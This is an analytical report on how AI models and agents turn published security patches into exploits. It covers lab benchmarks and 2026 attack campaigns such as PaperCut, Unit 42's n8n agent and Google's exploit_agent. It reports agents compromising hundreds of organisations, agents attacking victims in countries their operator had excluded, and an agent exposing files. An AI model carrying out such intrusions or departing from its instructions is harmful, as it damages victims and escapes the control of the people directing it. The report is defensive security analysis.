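Unsafe settings likely persist in part because nothing prompts the owner to change them. They usually have no advisory or automatic update, and the system works well with them. Changing a setting is also risky. A stricter permission can lock out a colleague or stop an old program that nobody knew was using the account, and the person who chose the setting may have left years ago. Even after the setting is corrected, an administrator can repeat it on the next server or account, whereas a patch normally stays installed.

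## How does matching scale with better models, retrieval and agents?

The harm from slow patching depends partly on how many published flaws attackers can exploit before owners install the fixes, and at what cost. AI affects this in three ways. Newer models are better at reading and writing code. Retrieval gives them advisories and fixes for flaws that weren't in their training data. As agents, they can try something, read the result and try again. Most experiments combine all three, but a few vary one and keep the others fixed.

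### Better models

The June 2026 N-day study by Xiao and colleagues is the most detailed measurement of what a better model adds. They gave several of Anthropic's models security fixes and asked them to exploit the flaws those fixes repaired. The public models ran with their misuse safeguards switched off.

The first part used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, a model received the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory, the original bug report and the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for the flaw. The models had no internet access.

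Six models each had three attempts at producing a proof of concept, in this case a crash. An attempt counted only if it crashed the old copy but not the fixed one, which showed that the model had hit the right flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 produced its first in eight minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*, but took about 80 minutes to reach 11.

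Mythos Preview was also more reliable. The researchers ran the three best models 50 times on each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. An attacker with a reliable model pays for fewer failed attempts.

The models then had to turn crashes into exploits. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine should not have been able to reach and, as with the crashes, it had to work only on the old copy. Mythos Preview built eight exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other models built none. Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at causing crashes but far ahead at exploiting them. Its first exploit took just under an hour and the eighth about 12 hours.

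The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Because the Windows source code is private, the models worked from the compiled program before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of its source, a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's short advisory. The researchers checked each submission by running it from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine, and used a language model to look for cheating.

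Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each used 13 of the flaws to crash Windows, Opus 4.8 used 15 and Mythos Preview used 18. The 18 crashes took Mythos Preview less than six hours and cost about $2,200. It was the only model to gain full control, which it did through eight flaws for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. SecurityWeek reports that all eight exploits were ready within 18 hours. Opus 4.8 came close to full control several times but could not combine the parts it had built.

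These times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, with attempts run in parallel. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon", but this overstates their results. An afternoon would have produced only some of the exploits, and even 12 to 18 hours produced them for fewer than half of the flaws. But 18 hours is far less than the week Windows Autopatch typically takes to roll out a patch.

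Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes using 13 of these 14 and five of the seven that Microsoft considered more dangerous. The numbers are small, but low ratings did not correspond to flaws that were hard for the model to trigger. A crash is less than an exploit, so this does not prove the 13 ratings wrong, but Mythos Preview did gain full control through one flaw rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft based its ratings on what human researchers can do. If so, an owner who postpones a patch because of a low rating may be relying on a judgement that no longer holds.

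The study tested only whether models could exploit a weakness, not whether they could identify targets. Neither kind of exploit would be enough on its own for a complete attack from outside. The Windows flaws require an account on the machine, and the Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's defences.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, shows a similar improvement over a longer period. In the main task, an agent receives a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and has to cause a crash that the fix prevents. When the benchmark came out in June 2025, the best model on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the flaws. On a sample of 300 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 22% when it had more time to reason and 7.7% when it had little.

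Scores then rose quickly. The security company depthfirst writes in its post *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* that Anthropic reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and credited better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic's later scores, copied on a page titled *CyberGym*, were 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Several companies now report more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*.

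Some of this rise is due to better scaffolding rather than better models, and the scores above 90% are hard to compare. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from faulty tasks, such as one whose description did not match the fix. CyberGym also covers only memory-handling errors in C and C++ programs. But the rise from about 20% to more than 80% in less than a year is too large for scaffolding or faulty tasks alone to explain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar acceleration in the length of cyber tasks that models could complete. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

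Mythos Preview is also no longer the strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another exploitation benchmark, so the June results are better read as a minimum for what the best current models can do.

### Advisories and fixes newer than the model

A model's training data can be enough for it to recognise and exploit an older flaw, but doesn't cover flaws disclosed after that data ended. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised a well-known flaw and wrote an exploit without looking anything up.

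For flaws newer than its training data, a model needs the details from an advisory or fix. Its training already covers the general kind of mistake, because most new flaws are new cases of familiar ones, such as failing to check the length of an input. Attackers therefore don't have to wait for a new model to use this month's flaws.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the age of a flaw matters. Its agent, K-REPRO, was given a fix to the Linux kernel and had to crash the version from just before it, without using the internet. The 100 flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for working exploits, so all were known to be exploitable. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, K-REPRO reproduced 34 of the 58 flaws fixed before the model's training data ended (59%) and 22 of the 42 fixed afterwards (52%). With so few flaws, this difference could easily be chance.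 The model's memory of older flaws may still have helped moderately, but K-REPRO clearly did not depend on it.

Three studies also measured what happens when a model gets more or less information about the same flaws. Two are the CyberGym and K-REPRO studies. In the third, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built CVE-GENIE, a system that tries to reproduce a flaw from its CVE entry.

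| Study | Information about the flaw | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, with GPT-4.1 | None | 3.5% |
| | Description | 9.4% |
| | Description and record of a crash | 13.1% |
| | Description, record of a crash and fix | 17.1% |
| Pu and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Fix without the developer's message | 39 of 100 |
| | Fix with the developer's message | 56 of 100 |
| Ullah and colleagues, with o3 and o4-mini | Description only | 9 of 15 |
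| | Everything except the fix | 10 of 15 |
| | Everything except the advisory | 11 of 15 |
| | Everything | 15 of 15 |

More information helped in every study. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 did almost five times as well with all the information as with the source code alone. That model is now old and its scores are low, and a model that solves most tasks from the description has much less to gain from the rest. The CVE-GENIE comparison is the weakest of the three. Ullah and colleagues chose 15 flaws that their system could already reproduce reliably with full information, which explains the perfect score, and the other scores differ by only one or two flaws. Still, the drop from 15 is large enough to matter, and so is the system's success on nine flaws with only a bare description.

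The K-REPRO result depended partly on the messages that developers usually attach to fixes to explain what they do. Pu and colleagues found that 13 of the 100 messages did not mention a flaw that could be triggered, 79 mentioned one without saying how to trigger it, and eight gave the steps. Removing the message made no overall difference to the success rate for the 13 but lowered it by 19 percentage points for the 79. Vaguer messages would therefore hinder attackers who use models like this one, but only partly, since the code alone was enough for 39 flaws. Vaguer messages would also make defenders more likely to overlook fixes. Makers of Linux distributions and Android phones have to copy each kernel fix into their own versions, which often takes dozens of days, and they sometimes overlook one for more than half a year.

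Documents can also mislead a model. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that K-REPRO never reproduced and attributed eight of the failures to a wrong or incomplete understanding of the flaw's cause. In one case, the agent kept trying to corrupt a kind of object mentioned in both the message and the changed code, but the real exploit corrupted a related object mentioned in neither.

Missing documents other than advisories caused failures too. CVE-GENIE could not install any vulnerable version of Discourse, a program for running online forums, because the instructions were on an outside website that its agents could not open. It also could not use demonstrations published as images or videos. An agent with a web browser and a model that can interpret images would have fewer of these limits.

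In all three comparisons, the model started with a flaw that someone had chosen and that was certainly present, so none of the results measures how well a model does when it has to choose the flaw. Fang and colleagues' agent could search the web, but they also gave it the right description. An attacker's agent would have to pick the relevant advisory out of the many thousands published each month, using what it could learn about a particular system.

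### Agents that can try again

An agent can run its own attempt, see why it failed and change it, while a model that only answers questions leaves the testing to its user. K-REPRO needed to revise its attempts in most of its 56 successful cases. Its first proof of concept worked in only six of them, and the average was about five versions.

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents, on 841 flaws in open-source software published between June 2024 and May 2025, after its models' training data ended. It reproduced 428 of them (51%), in 267 projects and 22 programming languages, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Of the 428, 231 had no public proof of concept to copy. In earlier trials, a successful case typically took 18 minutes. Ullah and colleagues cite a study in which 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws, or almost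 ten hours each. The two sets of flaws were different, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the time saved.

Success rates vary widely by type of software and type of flaw. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and frameworks, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. It could only type commands, so it could not reproduce flaws that required clicking through a program's windows. K-REPRO reproduced 64% of other flaws but 29% of race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

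CVE-GENIE divides the work among several agents, some of which check the others. Ullah and colleagues tested this design on the same 15 easy flaws. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none, even when it used o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. When the agents could not correct their work after feedback, the system reproduced five. Without the checking agents, it reproduced eight and reported more false successes. The agents sometimes built a mock version of the software and attacked that instead.

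K-REPRO did well with a single agent, but its task was easier in one respect because a conventional program had already set up the vulnerable kernel. CVE-GENIE's agents had to install the software themselves, and most of the variation between its runs came from that stage. K-REPRO also used newer models. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show whether better models make elaborate teams of agents unnecessary. Attackers can skip some of the setup because the target is already running, but without their own copy, they have to test on the target, where the owner may notice.

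Pu and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-5.1 Codex, and the stronger one turned out to be the cheaper.

| Model | Flaws reproduced | Average cost per flaw | Average time per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning | 47 of 100 | $4.66 | 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest reasoning | 56 of 100 | $4.02 | 19 minutes |

The averages include failures, which cost more than successes because the agent kept trying. The stronger model took fewer actions and gave up sooner on flaws it could not reproduce.

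Repeating the attempts helped at first. A second run with the stronger model reproduced 52 flaws, and the two runs together covered 63. A third run on the remaining flaws added one more, and later runs added none. Getting much past 64% would therefore take a better model or a different agent. Using different agents can help more than repetition. Wang and colleagues tried four agents on CyberGym with the same model, and each succeeded on 7% to 9% of the flaws, but together they covered 18%.

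Before language models, automatic tools could already reproduce some kernel flaws. The best of them, SyzDirect, tries huge numbers of inputs and steers them towards the code that the fix changed. It reproduced 42 of 100 flaws, taking almost 12 hours on average for each success. K-REPRO reproduced 57 of the 85 flaws from the same set that Pu and colleagues could rebuild, in an average of 17 minutes. The 15 missing flaws may have been harder than the rest, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SyzDirect, but K-REPRO would still have reproduced more flaws if it had failed on all 15.

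K-REPRO and CVE-GENIE cost a few dollars per flaw, compared with about $2,000 for the Windows exploits, because they mostly produced proofs of concept. A test by the AI security company Irregular comes closer to a whole attack. It gives a model a goal on real software or hardware without telling it how to get there, and the model may have to find a new flaw or use a known one in a realistic configuration. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. The scores mix known and new flaws, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in matching.

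### What cheaper exploits mean for rare software

An attacker usually pays once to prepare an exploit and can then use it on every system that has the flaw, so the cost per target depends on how many such systems there are. Suppose that preparing an exploit costs $22,000 by hand and $2,000 with AI. The first figure is an assumption, and the second is close to the cost per Windows exploit with Mythos Preview.

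| Vulnerable targets | Cost per target by hand | Cost per target with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $55 | $5 |
| 10 | $2,200 | $200 |

Attacking the rare program still costs 40 times as much per target as attacking the common one. But the extra cost has fallen from $2,145 per target to $195, so the rare program has lost about nine-tenths of the protection its rarity gave.

Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on what it earns. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* restates Carlini and colleagues' 2025 model, in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Suppose each victim is worth $500, and an exploit costs $22,000 by hand or $2,000 with AI. With 400 victims, the attacker makes $178,000 by hand and $198,000 with AI, only 11% more. With ten victims, the attacker loses $17,000 by hand and makes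 $3,000 with AI. Cheaper exploits make little difference to attacks on popular software, which were already profitable, but they can make attacks on rare software profitable for the first time.

The model leaves out what the attacker spends on each victim. Finding a vulnerable system, getting in without being noticed and turning the access into money all take work, and a cheaper exploit doesn't reduce it. If this work costs $300 per victim, only $200 of the $500 is left, and the attacker needs ten victims to recover the $2,000 spent on the AI exploit. If it costs more than $500, the attack loses money however cheap the exploit is. Preparing an exploit for rare software may also cost more than $2,000, because the attacker may have trouble getting a copy to test on and there may be little documentation for the AI to use.

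Agents could also reduce the cost per victim. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, distinguishes writing an exploit, which an attacker can do in advance, from the intrusion, which requires someone to work inside a live network. He argues that many low-value targets have been safe despite weak defences because there were too few skilled attackers, and they spent their time on victims who paid better. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls organisations with old software and too few security staff "trailing-edge organizations". They have the most to lose if Chauvin is right, since the shortage of skilled attackers and their own low value as targets may have protected them more than their defences did.

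### Were attackers short of time or of worthwhile flaws?

Attackers use very few of the flaws that are published. The security company Recorded Future identified 446 that attackers used in 2025, less than 1% of the number disclosed that year (nearly 50,000), according to its *AI Hype vs. Reality*. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Chauvin with the research group Epoch AI, uses a narrower comparison. In 2025, CISA added about 240 flaws to its KEV catalogue, equal to 6% of the about 4,000 new flaws rated critical, the highest severity.

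The share of that year's critical flaws that CISA listed is probably below 6%, because a flaw doesn't have to be critical or new to enter the KEV catalogue. The catalogue misses some attacks, but attackers still left most of the serious flaws alone.

Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit more flaws. He assumes that critical flaws are generally useful to attackers and that there were more of them than attackers could prepare exploits for. If he is right, AI should greatly increase the number of flaws used in attacks. He expects the distinction between flaws that attackers could exploit and flaws that they do exploit to disappear. He also expects a difficult period in 2026 and 2027, while AI finds old flaws faster than owners install the fixes. In the longer run, he expects exploit writing to matter less because fewer flaws will be left to find.

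Recorded Future gives more weight to lack of value as the reason most flaws go unused. Its analysts argue that attackers choose the few flaws with the best combination of reach, reliability and return, such as remotely exploitable ones in widely used software. On this view, most flaws would remain unused even if exploits were free. Attackers would use the same kinds of flaws as before, but sooner after disclosure. Recorded Future does expect some increase in the number of serious exploits, because there will be more flaws to choose from. The company sells a service that helps customers decide which flaws to patch first, and that service would be less useful if attackers used nearly all of them.

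The two explanations overlap, because whether a flaw is worth using depends on what it costs to use. In the example, the flaw with ten targets wasn't worth exploiting at $22,000 but was at $2,000. An observer in 2025 could have said that attackers ignored it because it had too little value, or because they lacked the cheap labour to make it profitable. Other flaws would stay unused at any price, either because hardly anyone runs the affected program where attackers can reach it, or because the flaw only offers a second way into systems they can already enter. Severity ratings don't separate these groups, since a flaw can be critical in a program with almost no users. Chauvin's comparison therefore can't show how many of the 4,000 would be used if exploits were cheaper.

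The record for 2026 so far weakly supports the value explanation. The KEV catalogue gained about 330 entries between the end of 2025 and early December 2026, compared with about 240 in all of 2025. This is a clear increase, but it is far below the 17-fold rise that would match Chauvin's count of critical flaws, and published flaws grew much faster. However, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so many attackers will have had to use weaker models for much of the year. Attackers also take time to adopt a new method, and CISA takes time to learn of the attacks. The ratio of exploited to published flaws is also a poor guide this year, because some of the many flaws that AI has added to the CVE catalogue are in software that was never worth attacking.

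A fairer test would follow the critical flaws published in a given month and count how many of them attackers had exploited a year later, separately for common and rare software. If time was the main constraint on attackers, the share of flaws exploited should rise for both, and most steeply for rare software, where few flaws used to be worth the effort. If value was the constraint, attackers should exploit flaws in common software sooner, while those in rare software stay mostly unused.

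## What have attackers done with AI and published software flaws?

Unlike the models in laboratory tests, attackers have to find vulnerable systems themselves and cope with the defences and unusual settings of real networks. During 2026, security companies described several attackers who used AI for this work. One broke into hundreds of organisations within days. Another let an agent choose which flaws to exploit and which targets to attack, but all the agent's attempts failed.

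### The PaperCut campaign of 2026

The largest confirmed case concerns PaperCut, the printer-management program that attackers had already exploited in 2023. On 27 August 2026, its maker released an advisory and emergency patches for two new flaws, which together let a stranger run commands on a PaperCut server. Four days later, one attacker started working on the flaws. The security company GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attackers, had been tracking this attacker's server since early July. GreyNoise believes the attacker probably speaks Russian.

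The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and used AI to develop an exploit from the advisory and from patched and unpatched copies of the program. At 18:39, just under four hours later, the exploit worked on an organisation's server in Australia. By 21:00 the attacker had an administrator account with power over all of that organisation's Windows computers and users.

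The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning, with hundreds of AI agents. They got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The attacker already had a working exploit and a list of targets, and worms spread this fast long before AI, so the four hours of preparation are better evidence of what AI contributed than the speed of the break-ins. The break-ins continued until the afternoon of 2 September, six days after the patch came out.

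In all, GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries. It could identify 395 of the organisations that ran them. Most of the break-ins did not go very far:

| What the attacker achieved | Victims |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on the PaperCut server | 440 |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 |
| Collected secrets of the operating system or the wider network | 147 |
| Took full control of the network | 12 |

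Full control followed in fewer than 3% of cases. It took between five and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at an American high school. Some of the 12 victims had still not patched Windows flaws from 2021, so the agents found a second known weakness once they were inside. Others ran PaperCut with far more network privileges than a printing program needs.

The figure of 12 doesn't mean that the other networks had good defences, because the attacker left many of them alone for days after getting in and may have gone back after GreyNoise's last observation. The count may also be slightly off, since GreyNoise's timeline places the first full takeover in Australia but its table of victims by country shows none there.

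Schools, universities and other educational organisations made up 204 of the 440 victims. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base rather than to the attacker targeting education. It could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell access to other criminals.

### How much of the work AI did

The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model use a computer, but with a DeepSeek model instead of OpenAI's. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. GreyNoise does not say whether the attacker ran a copy or used DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek could have refused requests or closed the attacker's account only if the attacker used its service.

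Blackpoint Cyber, a company that monitors its customers' networks, stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced it to the same attacker. During its investigation, it found a folder that anyone on the internet could open. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the contents, which included an AI assistant's running notes on what it had finished, what was blocking it and what to do next.

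Ordinary scripts did much of the repetitive work, such as checking which servers were reachable and retrying failed ones. The notes suggest that AI was most useful between those runs, when someone had to work out what had gone wrong and change the code. One file from 1 September sorts 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the exploit seemed to run but produced no result, and in 60 it worked but the next step failed. Later versions of the code dealt with some of these problems. When the attacker's own exploit was unreliable, the project also used one from Metasploit, a public collection of exploits.

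Blackpoint Cyber found nothing new in the attack techniques and thinks AI mainly reduced the effort of keeping a campaign going across hundreds of dissimilar systems. If that is typical, laboratory tests that stop at a working exploit miss much of what attackers gain from AI.

The two companies describe the human role differently. Blackpoint Cyber writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". GreyNoise told SC Media, for *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, that the "overwhelming majority" of the tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. The files show a person requesting work and interrupting a long scan, and in GreyNoise's timeline the AI asks for permission to continue. Both companies can be right, because a few human decisions of this kind can steer thousands of small tasks. The share of tasks done by AI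 is therefore weak evidence of who was in charge.

The attacker also told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and Iran. But 20 of the 440 victims were in countries on that list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. One of the South African victims lost control of its whole network. GreyNoise presents these attacks as agents departing from their instructions, though the reason is uncertain.

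A change to the exclusion list may partly explain this. Blackpoint Cyber found that the list changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims. But according to GreyNoise, all four were already on the exclusion list the evening before the main campaign, so a late addition can't be the full explanation. The agents may have ignored the list, a script may have failed to apply it, or the attacker's data may have put some servers in the wrong country.

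### The same product in 2023

Attackers exploited PaperCut both before and after AI could do this kind of work, which allows a rare comparison. In 2023, attacks began in mid-April, roughly two to six weeks after the patch, though one passage of the FBI and CISA warning gives early April as the start. In early May, a ransomware gang used the flaw to break into schools and other educational organisations, and in some cases stole and encrypted their data. In 2026, the attacker with the AI agents reached a first victim four days after the patch, having spent four hours of that time on the work.

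The two cases differ in an important way, so comparing them does not establish that AI cut weeks to days. Kovacs (2026) reported at the time, in *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day*, that other attackers were already using the 2026 flaws when PaperCut announced them. The time to exploit, counted from disclosure to the first known attack, was therefore below zero in 2026, whatever the AI agents did later. Nothing links those earlier attackers to AI. Anyone who read the news also knew from the first day that the flaws were usable and worth exploiting.

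Attacks before disclosure are also common enough that one case in 2026 need not reflect a trend. GreyNoise cites a finding by the company VulnCheck that attackers had used about 29% of 2025's known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day they were published.

The four hours are better evidence of speed than the comparison with 2023. They fit the times Xiao and colleagues measured in their N-day study. In *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, Riley (2026) also reports that security researchers, including the company Huntress, used language models to build working exploits for the same flaws within a day of disclosure. But there is no record of how long a skilled person would have needed for these two flaws without AI, so nobody can say how much time AI saved.

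It's also unclear how much the saved time mattered to the victims. Organisations that had installed the patch by 31 August were safe from this attacker, but the typical organisation takes weeks to finish fixing a flaw on the KEV list. Someone who needed three weeks to write the exploit by hand would still have found many unpatched servers, though fewer than 440. AI may have made a larger difference by letting one attacker follow up on hundreds of servers at once.

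### An agent that chose its own flaws

The PaperCut attacker picked the flaws and left much of the rest to AI. In a case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker let an AI agent choose the flaws as well. The agent used a DeepSeek model and received instructions through a messaging app. Unit 42 recovered the log of a session on 7 May 2026. All the flaws the agent tried were public, with exploits available online.

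The agent first tried a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 installations and judged only one vulnerable. The exploit failed there because it depended on settings the target didn't have. The agent then noted that Langflow was too little used to be worth more effort, compared ten kinds of product, and settled on two flaws in n8n, a program for automating office tasks.

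This time there were 25,209 exposed installations in China alone. The agent sampled about 100 and checked roughly 40. Most didn't respond, and three ran vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that worked without a login, but the only forms the agent found on those three required one. The agent then checked more than 50 other systems without finding an open form, and the log ends there.

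The agent matched flaws to systems competently. It read which versions the flaws affected, found systems running them and identified why the exploit would not work. But it chose the flaws without accounting for how rarely the right conditions would occur. The n8n flaws had severity scores of 10.0 and 9.9 out of 10, and the agent treated such scores, together with the program's popularity, as signs of a good opportunity. A severity score describes the damage a flaw can do where it is usable, not how many systems are set up in a way that makes it usable.

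Unit 42 argues that the agent failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been open to it. That is plausible for n8n, because the agent checked so few systems. Even if the sample was random, finding no usable systems among about 100 is compatible with as many as 3% of the installations in China being usable, or some 750. Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes is less convincing, because a person with a simple script could have checked 40 addresses in an afternoon.

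The same attacker had more success working by hand than with the agent. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix equipment that controls access to company networks, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a program for writing Python code. They returned to one target, a government body in Malaysia, over several days. Unit 42 confirmed these 14 successes out of more than 460 targets the attacker tried by either method. The true number may be higher, because the attacker had deleted a list of further targets.

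AI may have helped even here, since the attacker had given Codex access to the folders where they developed exploits. Unit 42 could not tell what Codex had done because the attacker had switched off storage of its responses. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes the attacker used. This is one of the few signs in these cases that a provider's controls hindered an attacker, though the attacker relied on another model.

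Unit 42 knows all this because the agent, when asked to share some files, mistakenly opened the attacker's entire home folder to the internet, including the exploits, target lists and the agent's logs. The logs are direct evidence of what the agent did, but weaker evidence that it acted alone, because Unit 42 recovered the attacker's first instruction and can't be sure there were no others.

### A system that turned patches into exploits

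Google made stronger claims than Unit 42. Google Threat Intelligence Group says in the title of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, that attacks by AI agents have crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe they found the first attack that AI carried out from start to finish.

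The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, waits for the makers of popular web software to publish patches. Its agents compare the code before and after each patch, infer the flaw, write an exploit and run it against targets without human approval. The flaws are therefore public by the time the system uses them, at least to anyone who can read a patch. Xiao and colleagues tested this risk in the laboratory, and an attacker now has such a system.

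As in the other cases, Google's evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. Riley reports that the server also held data from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google infers from comments in the code that the attackers speak Russian. One comment gives instructions for entering the access keys for the AI models, so a person set the system up, and "no human in the loop" describes only what happened afterwards.

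The stolen data means the attackers probably got into some websites, but it doesn't show how. The server also held password-guessing scripts, which could have produced some of the data without any exploit. Neither Otto nor Riley says how many victims there were or names a flaw that the system exploited. For PaperCut, by contrast, GreyNoise can list victims by country and say how far the attacker got in each group. Google's case is stronger evidence that attackers have built and run such a system than of how well it works.

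Google had reported only two months earlier that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. It now expects attackers who use language models to prefer patched flaws to undiscovered ones, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to study. That prediction is sensible, but attackers are still using new flaws. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

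AI doesn't reliably help attackers with zero-day exploits either. In May, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) described a criminal group that had planned to use one on a large scale. Google thinks the group's own mistakes probably interfered with the plan.

### PHP flaws that attackers tried before the fix

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws that had already been leaked. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October but could not determine whether it would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026).

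An attack on 17 October did not fully count as matching known flaws to unpatched systems, because owners had no patch to install. The attacker may have found the flaws independently or heard about them through the leak. Amazon saw only the attempt, which would look much the same whether a person or an AI model wrote it. AI's known contribution was to defence. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did.

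Once the patches were out, attackers were matching a known flaw to unpatched systems. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly after the release, and Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that attempts had reached millions by the next day. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. According to Otto, Google judged that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them.

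Useless exploits waste the time of both inexperienced attackers and defenders, who have to check whether each one is real. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor measure of danger, and the number of attempted attacks is not much better. Attempts were already widespread on 23 October, when Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, described attackers as having had "limited success".

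Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. Corvin connects the attacks to China but gives no sign that the attackers used AI. Many more websites went offline on 21 October, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that their operators had taken them down as a precaution, so the outages don't show that anyone had hacked them.

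### Which attackers investigators get to see

Blackpoint, Unit 42 and Google learned the details of their cases from servers that attackers had left open. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uncovered a separate campaign against firewalls by finding the attacker's server. These servers are unusually good evidence because they contain logs, notes and code that victims never see. But they come from careless attackers, and those who protect their servers may use AI just as much and leave only the traces that any break-in leaves.

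This could make AI attacks look less effective than they are, if careful attackers are also more skilled. It could also make AI look more common in attacks than it is, because attackers who let agents work unsupervised may get caught more often than those who work by hand. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself opened the server, a mistake its otherwise careful owner probably would not have made. Google also finds that autonomous attacks leave many traces and are easier to detect for now.

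One exposed server can also lead to several reports. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber described the same PaperCut campaign within days of each other. In October a third company, Hunt.io, published *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, which is based on an attacker's open folders and mentions victims in more than 45 countries. This may well be the same attacker, so a reader who counts reports could easily mistake one campaign for three.

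Each company also sees only part of what happens. In the May edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group says its findings come from break-ins its staff investigated, from Google's Gemini models and from its own research. It can therefore observe attackers who misuse Gemini, but it can observe those who run DeepSeek's models on private machines only if they leave a server open or attack one of Google's clients.

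The companies then decide what to publish, and most of them sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short summary of the November findings, also promotes a Google product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks' products alongside its findings. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of words like "era" and "threshold", though not to doubt the logs or victim counts, which would be risky to invent. It is also a reason to expect companies to publicly report an attack involving AI more readily than an equally harmful one without it.

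For the same reasons, these cases can't show what share of attacks on known weaknesses now involve AI, or whether such attacks succeed more often than others. Answering either question would require counting everyone who attacked the same flaw over the same period, including those who failed. PaperCut would have been a good flaw to study this way, since several attackers used it within a week, some of them before the patch. GreyNoise's figure of 440 servers covers only one of those attackers.

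## Do attackers also use AI for misconfigurations and published techniques?

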